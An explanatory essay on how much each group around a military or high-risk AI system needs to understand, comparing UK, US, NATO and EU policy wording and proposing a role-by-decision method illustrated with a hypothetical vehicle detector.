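# How much developers, operators, commanders and the public each need to understand about an AI system

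## What "appropriate understanding" means and who requires it

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), *appropriate understanding* is the minimum a person must know about an AI system to carry out their own responsibilities for it safely and lawfully. The term is used mainly in defence. Since 2020, the United States, NATO and the United Kingdom have each included it, or similar wording, in their principles for military AI, and the European Union has put comparable requirements into civilian law. Appropriate understanding matters most where a mistake can kill, such as in choosing military targets, controlling aircraft, running nuclear plants and treating patients. In these settings, many people share responsibility for a system that few of them built.

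*How much understanding is sufficient?*, a card in an ethics training tool for teams developing AI for the UK Ministry of Defence, outlines what each group needs to know. Operators need practical knowledge of how to deploy, monitor and manage the system, including its limits and the ways it fails, in a form simple enough to act on in real time. Decision-makers above them need a broader grasp of what the system can do, strategic risk, and ethical and governance issues. Supervisors need a broader view of performance and risk. Developers need in-depth technical knowledge of the design, the origin of the data, the failure states and the vulnerabilities, with full documentation.

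This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't set how much each person needs to understand. An operator should know the system's failure states, but there is no guidance on which ones or how precisely. The entries for supervisors and decision-makers are hard to tell apart. The card's question includes the public and policymakers, but its answer has no entry for either. The general test is circular, since each person should understand enough to trust that their decisions rest on "sufficient information". A companion card, *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, refers readers who ask about uninterpretable "black-box" systems back to the first card, which has nothing on them. The tool's makers, who worked with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, meant it to start discussions and state that it replaces neither an ethical risk assessment nor the ministry's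 policy. A project team that wants to know how much understanding is enough therefore has to look in the policy itself.

### Terms

This section illustrates its terms with a hypothetical detector that flags vehicles in aerial images as possible missile launchers. Its *operators* are the people who work directly with it or its outputs, including the intelligence analysts who check the vehicles it flags. A *commander* is anyone who decides whether, where and within what limits to use it, or who acts on its results without handling it. *Integrators* fit the detector into a larger system and into an organisation's procedures, and the *risk owner* is the named person who accepts the remaining risk.

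*Transparency* is the availability of information about how people built, tested and used a system. *Explainability* is how well someone can account for a system's behaviour, or for a single output, in terms a given person can follow. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) treats understanding as driven by both, but neither is understanding in itself. The developer can hand over a complete test report (transparency) and add a display that highlights the part of the image behind each nomination (explainability), and an analyst who has never opened the report may still not know that the detector does badly in snow.

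The analyst needs a sound *mental model*, a working picture of what the system does, when it fails and why. This picture is useful because it helps the analyst with *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One failure of reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led one to reject it.

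"Understanding the detector" can mean three rather different kinds of knowledge:

- **How it works inside.** A developer may know that the detector is a neural network, which combines pixel values with millions of learned numbers called weights to give each vehicle a score, and that it nominates every vehicle scoring above 0.8.
- **How it behaves across conditions.** An analyst may know that nine in ten nominations are correct in open desert and only five in ten in woodland. This share of positive outputs that are correct is the detector's *precision*. It depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all examined vehicles that really are launchers: where launchers are rarer, a larger part of the nominations will be false even if the software performs exactly as before.
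- **Why it gave one output.** Someone may be able to show that the detector nominated this particular lorry because of the long cylinder on its bed, and would have passed over the same lorry with a flat load.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who had read every weight in the network would still have to measure the woodland figure, and the analyst can use that figure without knowing what a weight is. JSP 936 separates the three in paragraph 60. It says that designers and operators may understand deeply how machine-learning systems train and decide in general, and still find it difficult or impossible to explain one decision in human terms. Testing can still establish the overall risk and performance, which is what the ministry thinks matters.

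Knowledge of a system's behaviour applies only within its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions, such as terrain, weather, sensor and type of target, in which developers have designed it to work and shown that it does. If nobody has tested the detector in snow, snow lies outside its domain, and the desert and woodland figures don't show how well it will work there.

### The UK principle and JSP 936

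*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, requires that AI-enabled systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and that the means of understanding them be an explicit part of the design. This is one of the statement's five ethical principles, which followed more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts.

In the explanation below the principle, the ministry ties the level of understanding to what a person needs to act ethically in a given role with a given system. It says this "may" include the general characteristics, benefits and limits of AI, the system's purposes and proper environment (including situations in which nobody should use it), its performance and its failure states. The ministry firmly requires only that staff be trained and competent, and that it be able to audit either the system or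 its outputs "to a level that satisfies" the people formally responsible. That is the closest the principle comes to a measure, but a strict officer and a lenient one could set very different levels for the same detector.

The principle covers suppliers, allied forces and civilians as well as the ministry's own staff. The ministry promises to be as open with these outside groups as national security permits about what its systems do and how it intends to use them, but it considers absolute transparency neither desirable nor practicable.

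JSP 936, dated November 2024, turned the principle into a directive for all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life. It lists object-detection software for intelligence and surveillance as an example of what falls in scope, so the launcher detector would plainly qualify. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which staff are to apply as far as they can in the context.

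The difference matters in paragraphs 59 to 65, which deal with understanding. Paragraphs 59 and 60 are explanatory and contain neither verb. The main obligation, in paragraph 61, is that teams *must* identify the groups that interact with the AI or its development, and *must* analyse those interactions to determine what level of understanding each group needs. Most of the rest is recommendation. Explanations *should* suit each group's needs (62). There *should* be mechanisms to give each group the understanding it needs throughout the system's life, including the knowledge that the system contains AI (63). Where the AI interacts with other systems, teams *should* understand how it behaves in combination with them (65). Under paragraph 64, teams *must* take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when they share information, and *should* find another route to sufficient understanding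 where good reasons prevent full visibility.

The cautious interpretation of the directive is that some mechanism for understanding is compulsory and that paragraph 63 gives advice on its form and reach. Read strictly, these paragraphs only require a team to work out how much its analysts need to know and to protect secrets while informing them, and making sure the analysts know it is good practice. That reading is probably too strict, because earlier in the directive the ministry repeats the 2022 principle word for word, including its "must", and orders staff to apply it whatever the maturity of the technology. The directive also says that teams must define the operating context and communicate it to risk owners and operators (75), and that every model for real-world use must come with the information its users need to judge the risk (165), which should include its known errors and weaknesses.

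If a team cannot comply with a requirement, the ministry allows it to tailor the directive, provided it assesses and manages the added risk. The cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

### The United States, NATO and the political declaration

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development processes and its operational methods. The department listed some ways to achieve this, including auditable methods and data sources and transparent design documentation. These mostly concern how people made the system and how they operate it, so an analyst could know all of this and still not know the woodland figure.

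NATO's members agreed six principles in October 2021. The corresponding one, "explainability and traceability", requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with review and validation by NATO or by individual nations. This requirement is weaker than it looks because it applies to the software rather than to the people using it. The launcher detector could be understandable to anyone who studied it even if nobody on the night shift had done so.

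The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, is not legally binding, but it is the most specific of the three about people. Under it, endorsing states should train both those who use a military AI system and those who approve its use to "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This stated purpose makes it possible to ask whether a given analyst knows enough to make such judgements, though the declaration leaves that assessment to each government.

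### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties mainly on providers and deployers. In the European Commission's example, a company that develops a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it is the deployer.

Article 2(3) of the Act, quoted in an analysis on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog, exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The reasons given in *Recital 24* are that a treaty article reserves national security to the member states and that defence policy falls under public international law. An army's launcher detector is therefore exempt, but if the manufacturer sold the same software to a disaster-relief agency for finding stranded vehicles, the exemption would not cover that use. The Act is also worth comparing with the defence texts because it is more detailed about what information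 should reach a system's users.

Article 4 covers "AI literacy" and applies to AI systems generally. Its original wording, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, required providers and deployers to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI for them. They had to take account of those people's knowledge and training, the context of use and the people the AI would be used on. The duty took effect in February 2025. An amendment was proposed that November as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of simplifications. It would have replaced the requirement with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

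The final law is a compromise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still requires providers and deployers to act, but they must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It adds that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators explained that strict obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and that the burden fell hardest on small firms. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

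Nobody had defined a "sufficient level" under the old wording either, but a regulator could have argued that a firm's staff fell below one. The new sentence makes that argument much weaker. Guidance may still make the standard clearer, since the Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board has to recommend common objectives.

Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must make such a system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Providers must therefore give deployers what was described above as knowledge of behaviour across conditions.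 They must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". *Recital 72*, which accompanies the article and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets a wider aim, that deployers should also be able to understand how the system works.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, concerns the people whom a deployer assigns to oversee the system. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article's only number is the minimum of two competent people who must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before a deployer acts on it. Law-enforcement and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.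 The article does not specify how much each person must know.

The omnibus also postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, the loosened Article 4 sets the duty on staff knowledge.

### Words of degree

Before most of these texts appeared, Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, asked what level of understandability is appropriate for an AI weapon in a given instance of use, and how anyone could ensure that a system met it. Governments have since described the required level in general terms, such as "appropriate".

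| Text | Whose understanding | Words that set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle, 2020 | Relevant personnel | "appropriate" |
| NATO principle, 2021 | No group named; the duty attaches to applications | "appropriately" |
| UK Ministry of Defence, principle of 2022 | Relevant individuals | "appropriately" |
| Political declaration, 2023 | People who use a system or approve its use | "sufficiently" |
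| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936, paragraph 61 | Groups that interact with the AI or its development | "sufficient" |
| AI Act, Article 4, before July 2026 | Staff and others who operate AI | "sufficient", "to their best extent" |
| European Union, Article 4 since July 2026 | The same people | No specific level |
| European Commission, Article 13 | Deployers | "sufficiently" |
| European Commission, Article 14 | People assigned to oversight | "properly", "as appropriate and proportionate" |

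There is a decent case for this vagueness. JSP 936 covers both the launcher detector and a language model in a personnel office, and any single standard would be too demanding for the personnel clerk or far too lax for the analyst. The ministry openly declines to provide a scale of dependability and leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence justifies people's reliance on a system.

A policy can let each project set the level of understanding and still require the project to record that level and check that people have reached it. The ministry's directive does about half of this. Paragraph 61 requires the analysis that should produce a level for each group, but nothing in paragraphs 59 to 65 requires anyone to test the group afterwards. Paragraph 185 does require training and supervision until staff acquire "sufficient competence", but the ministry acknowledges in paragraph 182 that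 it had set no competency profiles for any AI-specific role when it published the directive.

Suppose two teams field the launcher detector. One tells its analysts that performance is "reduced" in woodland. The other requires its analysts to learn that half the woodland nominations are wrong and tests them on it before their first shift. Both teams could claim that their analysts have an appropriate understanding, and no text in the table contains a figure that would prove the first team wrong.

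## Working out the depth each role needs

A team can work out how much each person needs to know from the decisions that person makes. The UK Ministry of Defence obliges teams to determine the level of understanding each group needs, but its directive doesn't tell them how. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. List the roles of everyone who builds, fits, uses, approves or inspects the system, and of the people its use affects.
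2. List the decisions each role makes about the system or its outputs.
3. For each decision, ask which facts could change it.
4. Remove the facts that the person could get from someone else in time.
5. Write the rest as statements that someone can test.
6. Demand more where a wrong decision would do more harm.

The main published schemes for matching information to people each help with only one or two of these steps, and some give bad advice to a team that uses job titles to apply them.

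Suppose an army wants to use the launcher detector, which is still at an early stage, to find targets for air strikes. In its developers' tests, all run in dry, open country, it flagged 95% of the real launchers and wrongly flagged 2% of the other vehicles. Nobody has yet measured how it performs in woodland, rain or snow, which are all outside its operational design domain.

### Roles and job titles

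*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles that several later schemes borrow. *Creators* build, own or maintain the system. *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs, and *executors* make decisions informed by those outputs. *Decision-subjects* are the people those decisions affect, *data-subjects* are people whose personal data helped train the system, and *examiners* test, audit or investigate it.

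In one of their scenarios, which is similar to the launcher detector, a machine-learning system helps a military force recognise a person it intends to kill or capture. The analysts are operators, the mission commander is the executor, and whoever the system identifies as the target is the decision-subject. If a tribunal later reviews the order to engage, its members are examiners.

The Ministry of Defence uses the same six headings in the second part of JSP 936, according to *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, another card in its ethics training tool. The card counts procurement managers as creators, which is useful because the person who signs the contract may decide what test evidence the supplier has to hand over.

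The list is a good check for omissions. A team working from memory would probably think of the developer, the analyst and the commander, but might forget the tribunal, or the lorry driver whom a false nomination puts in danger. The list fits defence less well in other places, since integrators share a heading with data scientists and the risk owner has no obvious heading. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (Boardman and McNeish) describes a much wider group of people who influence what a military AI system does, including those who write its requirements, choose its training data and set the rules of engagement. A team should add any of these people who make decisions of their own.

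Job titles are a poor guide to these roles. The card lists intelligence analysts under both operators and executors, and Tomsett and colleagues say that one person can hold any combination of roles. In their bank example, they count senior staff as the executors because those staff wrote the rule that turned the score into a refusal, although the employee who tells the customer that the loan is refused looks like the decision-maker. Tomsett and colleagues could not settle who the executor is in medicine, where the doctor chooses which treatments to offer and is responsible for that choice, but the patient has the final say.

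When one person holds two roles, the team should combine the two lists of required knowledge. A senior analyst who can also approve strikes on the night shift needs to know what the detector tends to mistake for a launcher, and whether anyone has tested it in the area below. Training that analyst only as an operator because of the job title would leave out the second. Combining the roles also means that no second person checks the nomination, and extra knowledge doesn't fully make up for that. Developers who test their own work, which the card notes is not unusual, are in a similar position. They know more about the detector than any outside examiner would, but they are the least likely to look hard for its faults.

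*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) goes further and drops stakeholder groups because, it argues, they aren't clearly distinct. It scores the system on what its explanations offer, such as an indication of confidence or an answer to a contrastive question ("why this lorry and not that one?"). The objection to the groups is fair, but the scoresheet doesn't specify who each explanation is for, so a team can't use it to work out whether the analyst or the commander needs the confidence figure. Grouping people by the decisions they make avoids both problems.

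### Which facts bear on a decision

Some of the decisions on a list may not be real decisions. Boardman and McNeish report six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed, each a matter of degree. Three are the freedom to choose between courses of action, the means to change the system's behaviour, and the time to do so. The other three are knowledge of the situation, of the system, and of how the system will behave in different circumstances. An analyst who has four seconds for each nomination and no way of rejecting one isn't deciding anything. Teaching the analyst more about the detector won't change that, so the job has to be redesigned first.

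For genuine decisions, Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, offers a way of sorting the relevant facts. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't know everything about it that matters for explaining it. The same system can therefore be clear to one person and opaque to another. To say what each person is missing, Zednik borrows four questions that the cognitive scientist David Marr asked about vision and other mental abilities:

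- **What does the system do?** The answer describes which outputs follow from which inputs. Zednik assigns this question to operators.
- **Why does it do that?** The answer connects inputs and outputs to things in the world. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects ask this.
- **How does it do it?** The answer describes the steps between input and output, which creators need if they are to change them.
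- **Where does it happen?** The answer identifies the hardware that carries out each step, and again matters mostly to creators.

Zednik uses a bank's loan software to illustrate what each role needs to know. A teller has to know the format for a date of birth and which number to pass on. The back-office employee who receives the number 0.794 has to know that it means a high risk of default. An examiner has to find out whether the software treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, and an engineer who wants to stop it from doing so needs to know which internal variables to alter.

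Most of these people need to know how the system's outputs relate to the outside world, but don't need to look inside the system. Zednik's military example is a probably apocryphal story about a neural network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise the weather. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, would probably have highlighted the clouds. Zednik thinks such a heatmap would help both the officer deciding whether to fire and a court investigating afterwards.

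A heatmap would be more useful to a tester than to the officer. A tester with a few heatmaps could have found the fault months earlier and either had it fixed or told the officer not to trust the network when the weather changed. The officer would then need the warning but not the heatmap. The person who needs to discover a fact is often not the person who needs to know it when making a decision.

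Which question an operator needs answered also depends on what the operator does. Zednik's teller only passes a number along, so "what" is enough. The launcher analyst judges whether each nomination is right, so has to ask why a vehicle looked like a launcher. Zednik allows for such exceptions. For instance, creators can use heatmaps to decide what to change, and investigators may need to know where a wrecked self-driving car stored its data.

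Tomsett and colleagues divide the facts more coarsely, into explanations of outputs and information about the system's inner workings and training data. They think creators and examiners need both, and that an executor who doesn't operate the system will gain little from the second. The reverse seems true of the commander using the launcher detector, who may never need to know why one lorry scored 0.83. Where the developers collected their images and ran their tests, however, could determine whether the detector should fly at all.

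### What a fact is worth

A fact matters to a decision only if learning it could change what someone chooses. Decision theorists measure how much it matters by its *value of information*, which is the expected result of choosing with the fact minus the expected result of choosing without it. The numbers below are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

A commander is deciding whether to use the detector in a new area. There is a 20% chance that the area is outside the tested conditions, perhaps because the map is old and woodland has spread. Using the detector gains 10 if the area is within those conditions and loses 60 if it is not. Staying out of the area gains 0.

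- **Deploying without knowing:** 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. Staying out is better, so a commander who doesn't know gets 0.
- **Finding out first:** the commander deploys only if the area is inside, and can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Knowing whether the area is inside the tested conditions is therefore worth 8 − 0 = 8. Knowing how many layers the detector's neural network has is worth nothing to this commander, because with fifty layers or a hundred, deploying without knowing about the area still comes to −4 and staying out to 0. A developer who has to fit the software onto a drone's small processor might well need to know the number of layers, so "not required" always means not required for a particular decision.

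Deploying blind breaks even when the chance of being outside is one in seven, or about 14%, so a commander who can get no better information needs to know only whether the chance is above or below that. A reconnaissance report that is right 90% of the time, whichever kind of area it describes, is worth 6 here. A report that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even when it is favourable, deploying is expected to do no better than staying out.

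Real teams will rarely have such exact numbers, but for most facts they can simply ask "what would you do differently if you knew this?" That question is enough to show that nobody needs to be taught the number of layers. The more serious weakness is that the method covers only decisions and facts that someone has thought of. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) points out that every group has reason to worry about "unknown unknowns", the situations that neither the system nor the people around it have anticipated. This is a reason to teach analysts and commanders a little more than the calculation supports. Knowing that the detector learned from examples, and may respond to features no person would notice, changes no decision on the list, but it could help an analyst suspect a failure nobody predicted.

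Someone isn't entitled to a fact just because it would be valuable to them. A missile crew would benefit greatly from learning how to hide from the detector, and Tomsett and colleagues use a very similar case to show that the interests of decision-subjects and executors can clash.

### Leaving knowledge with someone else

Nobody has to memorize every valuable fact. The commander in the example could call the developers to ask about the new area. If the delay cut the gain from 10 to 6, finding out would be worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 instead of 8. Calling is still much better than guessing, but already knowing the answer is worth 3.2 more. If the target would be gone before the developers answered, the call would be worth nothing and the commander would have to know already.

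This only works if the commander realises there is something to ask, and the other person is on duty, has the answer and can give it in usable terms. A commander can leave the detailed test results to a specialist, but needs to know that the detector may fail outside the conditions of its tests, because otherwise they would have no reason to call the specialist. When AI advises an operator, the Ministry of Defence recommends that teams identify alternative sources of information and where they come from. A good list would show which questions an analyst can refer to someone else.

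Preece and colleagues suggest keeping the explanation of an output in a single package with three layers, from which each person takes what they need:

- **Traceability** ties the explanation to what happened inside the model, to show that the system "did the thing right". It is mainly for developers and for researchers who study how such models work.
- **Justification** links the input to the output in meaningful terms, to show that it "did the right thing". It is mainly for developers and users.
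- **Assurance** refers to policy and gives wider grounds for confidence in the system. It is mainly for users and for people concerned with ethics, such as policymakers and critics.

If the detector nominates a lorry as a launcher, the first layer might be a heatmap of the lorry and the second a label reading "long cylinder on the bed". The third might show similar lorries that were carrying pipes and that the detector had correctly not nominated.

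*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) illustrates the layers with an imagined surveillance operation. Software watching a public market flags a crowd as violent. Sound recordings then reveal rhythmic chanting, and someone who knows the area recognises a harmless local dance. The first layer would show which movements set off the alarm, the second what the activity probably meant, and the third that the system had evaluated both harmless and aggressive possibilities. The example supports the paper's case for layered explanations, but the most important fact, that people there dance like this, came from a person with local experience, and a team that listed only facts about the software would have missed it.

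With a shared package, the analyst, the developer and a later investigator all work from the same record. The package doesn't determine how much of that record each of them must absorb. It is also built around outputs, but the commander has to choose an area before the detector has produced any. Preece and colleagues also warn that more information doesn't necessarily improve people's performance, and that a plausible picture can simply confirm what someone already believes unless counterexamples come with it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that different groups' needs can conflict, since the formal documentation required for compliance may get in the way of the simplicity that end-users want.

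Other schemes use only two groups. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning separates explanations for the people who develop, certify and investigate a system from explanations for those who use it in operation, such as pilots. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, similarly separates features that people see while using a system, such as confidence indicators, from features used to govern it, such as independent audits. Either division would stop a team from giving the analyst a developer's manual, but neither has a natural place for the commander, who never sees the screen and whose decisions depend on more than audit reports.

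The first four steps, applied to the launcher detector, give something like this:

| Role | Decisions | Required knowledge | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which data to train on; what score triggers a nomination; when to release a version | Origin and gaps of the data; errors in each tested condition; effect of changing the trigger score; known causes of failure | Tonight's targets and plan of operations |
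| Integrator | Which sensors to connect; what happens when an image or data link fails | Sensors and image quality used in the tests; what the detector does with a poor image; which other systems rely on its output | How training set the weights |
| Analyst (operator) | Whether to accept, reject or refer each nomination | Share of nominations likely to be correct here; common lookalikes; signs of untested conditions; that one launcher in twenty goes unflagged even in good conditions | Number of layers; training method |
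| Commander | Whether and where to use the detector; what confirmation to require before a strike | Tested conditions and how the area compares; both error rates; how long a proper check takes | Why one vehicle got its score |
| Risk owner | Whether to accept the remaining risk; when to withdraw the detector | Strength of the test evidence; worst credible outcome; who watches for problems in service | How to operate the display |
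| Public and legislators | Whether to support, fund or restrict this use | What the detector is for; who answers for mistakes; what checks precede a strike | The exact trigger score |

### Statements that someone can test

Two examiners could disagree about whether an analyst had mastered a topic such as "common lookalikes". The best-known attempt to make requirements in this field testable is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It covers five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each group has its own scale of levels, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

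*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the thinking behind the draft and gives a shortened version of the investigators' scale as it applies to robots. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the scale for users.

| Level | Users receive | Accident investigators receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on scenarios and general principles of operation | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
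| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

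An assessor records yes or no for whether the system has a given feature. Each group's level is assessed separately, so a system can reach level 4 for investigators and level 1 for users. Investigators' levels build on one another, but users' levels did not in the draft, so a designer could replace the manual with an interactive guide.

The standard's transparency levels specify what a supplier has to provide, which is valuable in a contract, but a high level doesn't guarantee that any analyst understands the detector. The standard also has no scale for a commander who acts on the results without using the system. It has none for developers either, because the drafters treated them as people who apply the standard.

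Winfield and colleagues say some of these difficulties arose because they didn't know what people wanted the transparency for. This made it hard to say what the standard should require or how to measure compliance, since they were setting levels without a list of the decisions people needed the transparency to make.

Designers raised a similar problem. Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design or build algorithmic systems, mostly in Europe and many of them in small companies. They showed each person one of the first three user levels alongside a scenario from the standard. Four thought the level was appropriate, half thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and the rest rejected it. A software engineer with thirty years' experience complained that level 1 gave no information about the users or "what things they might need to know". The sample is small and the designers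 weren't the users, but the complaint is correct.

The standard's habit of recording why a level isn't needed is well worth copying. Winfield and colleagues give the example of an invented company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals. The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and records that it doesn't need 3 and 4 because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds are enough to signal. The "not required" column in the table of roles serves the same purpose. The team has to justify what it leaves out, and a later investigator can check that justification.

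Nuclear power has the better model for stating what people need to know. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators*, in its 2007 edition for pressurised water reactors, lists about 5,100 things that reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct them, should know or be able to do. It rates the importance of each item separately for the two grades on a five-point scale, so an item can be rated as more important for senior operators than for the operators they direct. Examiners use the catalogue, now in a newer edition (Tindell and Cushing, 2020), to write licensing examinations.

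The statements are narrow. One group in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (2021), for the AP1000 reactor, covers knowledge of how particular conditions and malfunctions affect components of the system that controls the volume and chemistry of the cooling water. A correction slip restored two missing items, on a heat exchanger and a set of valves, and gave each a single importance rating, 3.1 and 3.2 respectively, so separate ratings for the two grades may not be universal practice now.

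Nobody should write 5,100 statements for a vehicle detector. Reactors of one type stay much the same for decades, while developers may retrain a detector several times in a year, and someone would have to revise the list each time. A dozen or so statements for each role would already be far more than most defence policies demand. They should say what the person has in front of them, what they must do with it and how well:

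- Given the map and forecast for a new area, the commander says within two minutes whether they match the tested conditions, and names any mismatch.
- Given the expected number of launchers and other vehicles, the analyst estimates the share of nominations that will be correct to within ten percentage points.
- Shown twenty nominations, five of them from images taken in snow, the analyst refers at least four of those five.

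The figures in these statements are also hypothetical. A real team should base its own on the decision they inform. If the analyst would treat a nomination the same way whether 30% or 40% of nominations were correct, then a figure precise to ten percentage points is enough.

### Raising the standard with the harm

Severity also affects how much evidence a commander needs. In the value-of-information example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 60, deploying blind makes sense as long as the chance of being outside the tested conditions is below 14%. If the loss were 600, because the strikes would fall near a town, the limit would drop to 1.6%. The commander would still need to know whether the area is within the tested conditions, but would have to be more than 98% sure that it is, instead of about 86%.

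Existing policies apply this idea to systems more than to people. Winfield and colleagues recommend that an ethical risk assessment guide the choice of transparency levels, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher ones. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to demonstrate an AI component's performance with confidence that matches the risk of failure. It also rates the risk of each use of AI, from minor to critical, to decide who must approve it. Approval for minor risks stays within one part of the department, while critical ones can go to ministers. A project could use the same rating to set the pass mark for its analysts and commanders.

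A little evidence suggests that people demand more transparency as the stakes rise. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), a panel rated the minimum transparency it would accept for five uses of AI in medicine, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose from 6.54 for informing patients to 7.18 for informing clinicians, 7.44 for triage, 7.68 for diagnosis and 7.71 for treatment. But the whole rise is just over one point, the panel was small, and individual ratings typically varied by two to four points, so the paper treats the figures only as signals. Perhaps more interestingly, the panel wanted a good deal of transparency even for the least risky use.

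A single rating for the whole system can still mislead, because harm depends on the decision. The same detector might count lorries at a border crossing in the morning and nominate targets in the afternoon. An analyst's mistakes also differ in their consequences. The commander may catch a wrongly accepted nomination before a strike, but if the analyst rejects a real launcher, probably nobody will look at it again. The analyst may therefore need to meet a higher standard for rejecting nominations than for accepting them, at least where a missed launcher could fire on a city.

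## Developers, integrators and testers: what they must know and pass on

Everyone else's knowledge of the launcher detector starts with the people who build and test it. They have to record the test conditions so that a commander can compare a new area with them, and review and sort the detector's errors so that an analyst can learn which objects it often mistakes for launchers.

### What developers and testers need to know

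The detector learned to recognise launchers from labelled images, so its developers need to know those images well. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to record where data came from, starting at the point of collection. It also recommends showing that the data are relevant to the operational design domain, complete, balanced and accurate. Balancing the data may mean over-representing launchers, because they are rare and a training set with realistic proportions might contain too few to learn from. Accuracy covers the camera as well as the labels, because a detector trained on images from one sensor may do poorly on images from another.

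Gaps in the training data are harder to see than errors. If most of the launcher images came from two exercise areas, the detector may have learned features of the ground there. A team short of images may generate artificial ones, and the ministry warns that AI can respond to different features of these than a person would. For instance, computer-drawn launchers might have slightly sharper edges than photographed lorries, and the detector could learn to look for sharp edges.

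Developers also need to know why they made their design choices, including their choice of success measure. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a detector that never nominates anything is 99% accurate, so someone who sees only the accuracy figure could approve a useless system.

Testers can know much less about the network, but they need to know how the developers collected and divided the images. The UK Ministry of Defence requires three separate sets: training data, test data that developers use to decide when to stop training, and verification data for an independent team. If the developers filmed one launcher for a minute and split the frames at random, all three sets would contain nearly identical pictures, and the detector could score well by recognising that one vehicle. The ministry recommends collecting verification data separately where possible.

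Tests must cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Teams must also show that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. The detector doesn't have to find launchers in snow, but its developers must know how it responds to images of snow. Withholding nominations and warning the analyst would be safe, but carrying on as usual probably wouldn't be.

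The same applies to deliberate interference. An enemy who added mislabelled images to the training set could teach the detector to ignore launchers with a certain painted mark. An enemy without access to the data might still fool it with a misleading pattern on a vehicle's roof. Teams must analyse both kinds of attack, so developers need to know who could have altered the images as well as who took them.

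### Why the trace from requirement to code breaks

In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it and back. If they wrote a launcher detector by hand, they might start with the requirement to flag 95% of launchers in open country. They would break this into detailed rules, such as measuring the length of the load, and write code and a test for each rule. Anyone who found a strange line of code could look up why it was there.

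The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that machine-learning teams often lose this trace when they reach the detailed rules. Nobody writes a rule about the load. Instead, training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and there may be no weight or group of weights that represents the load's length.

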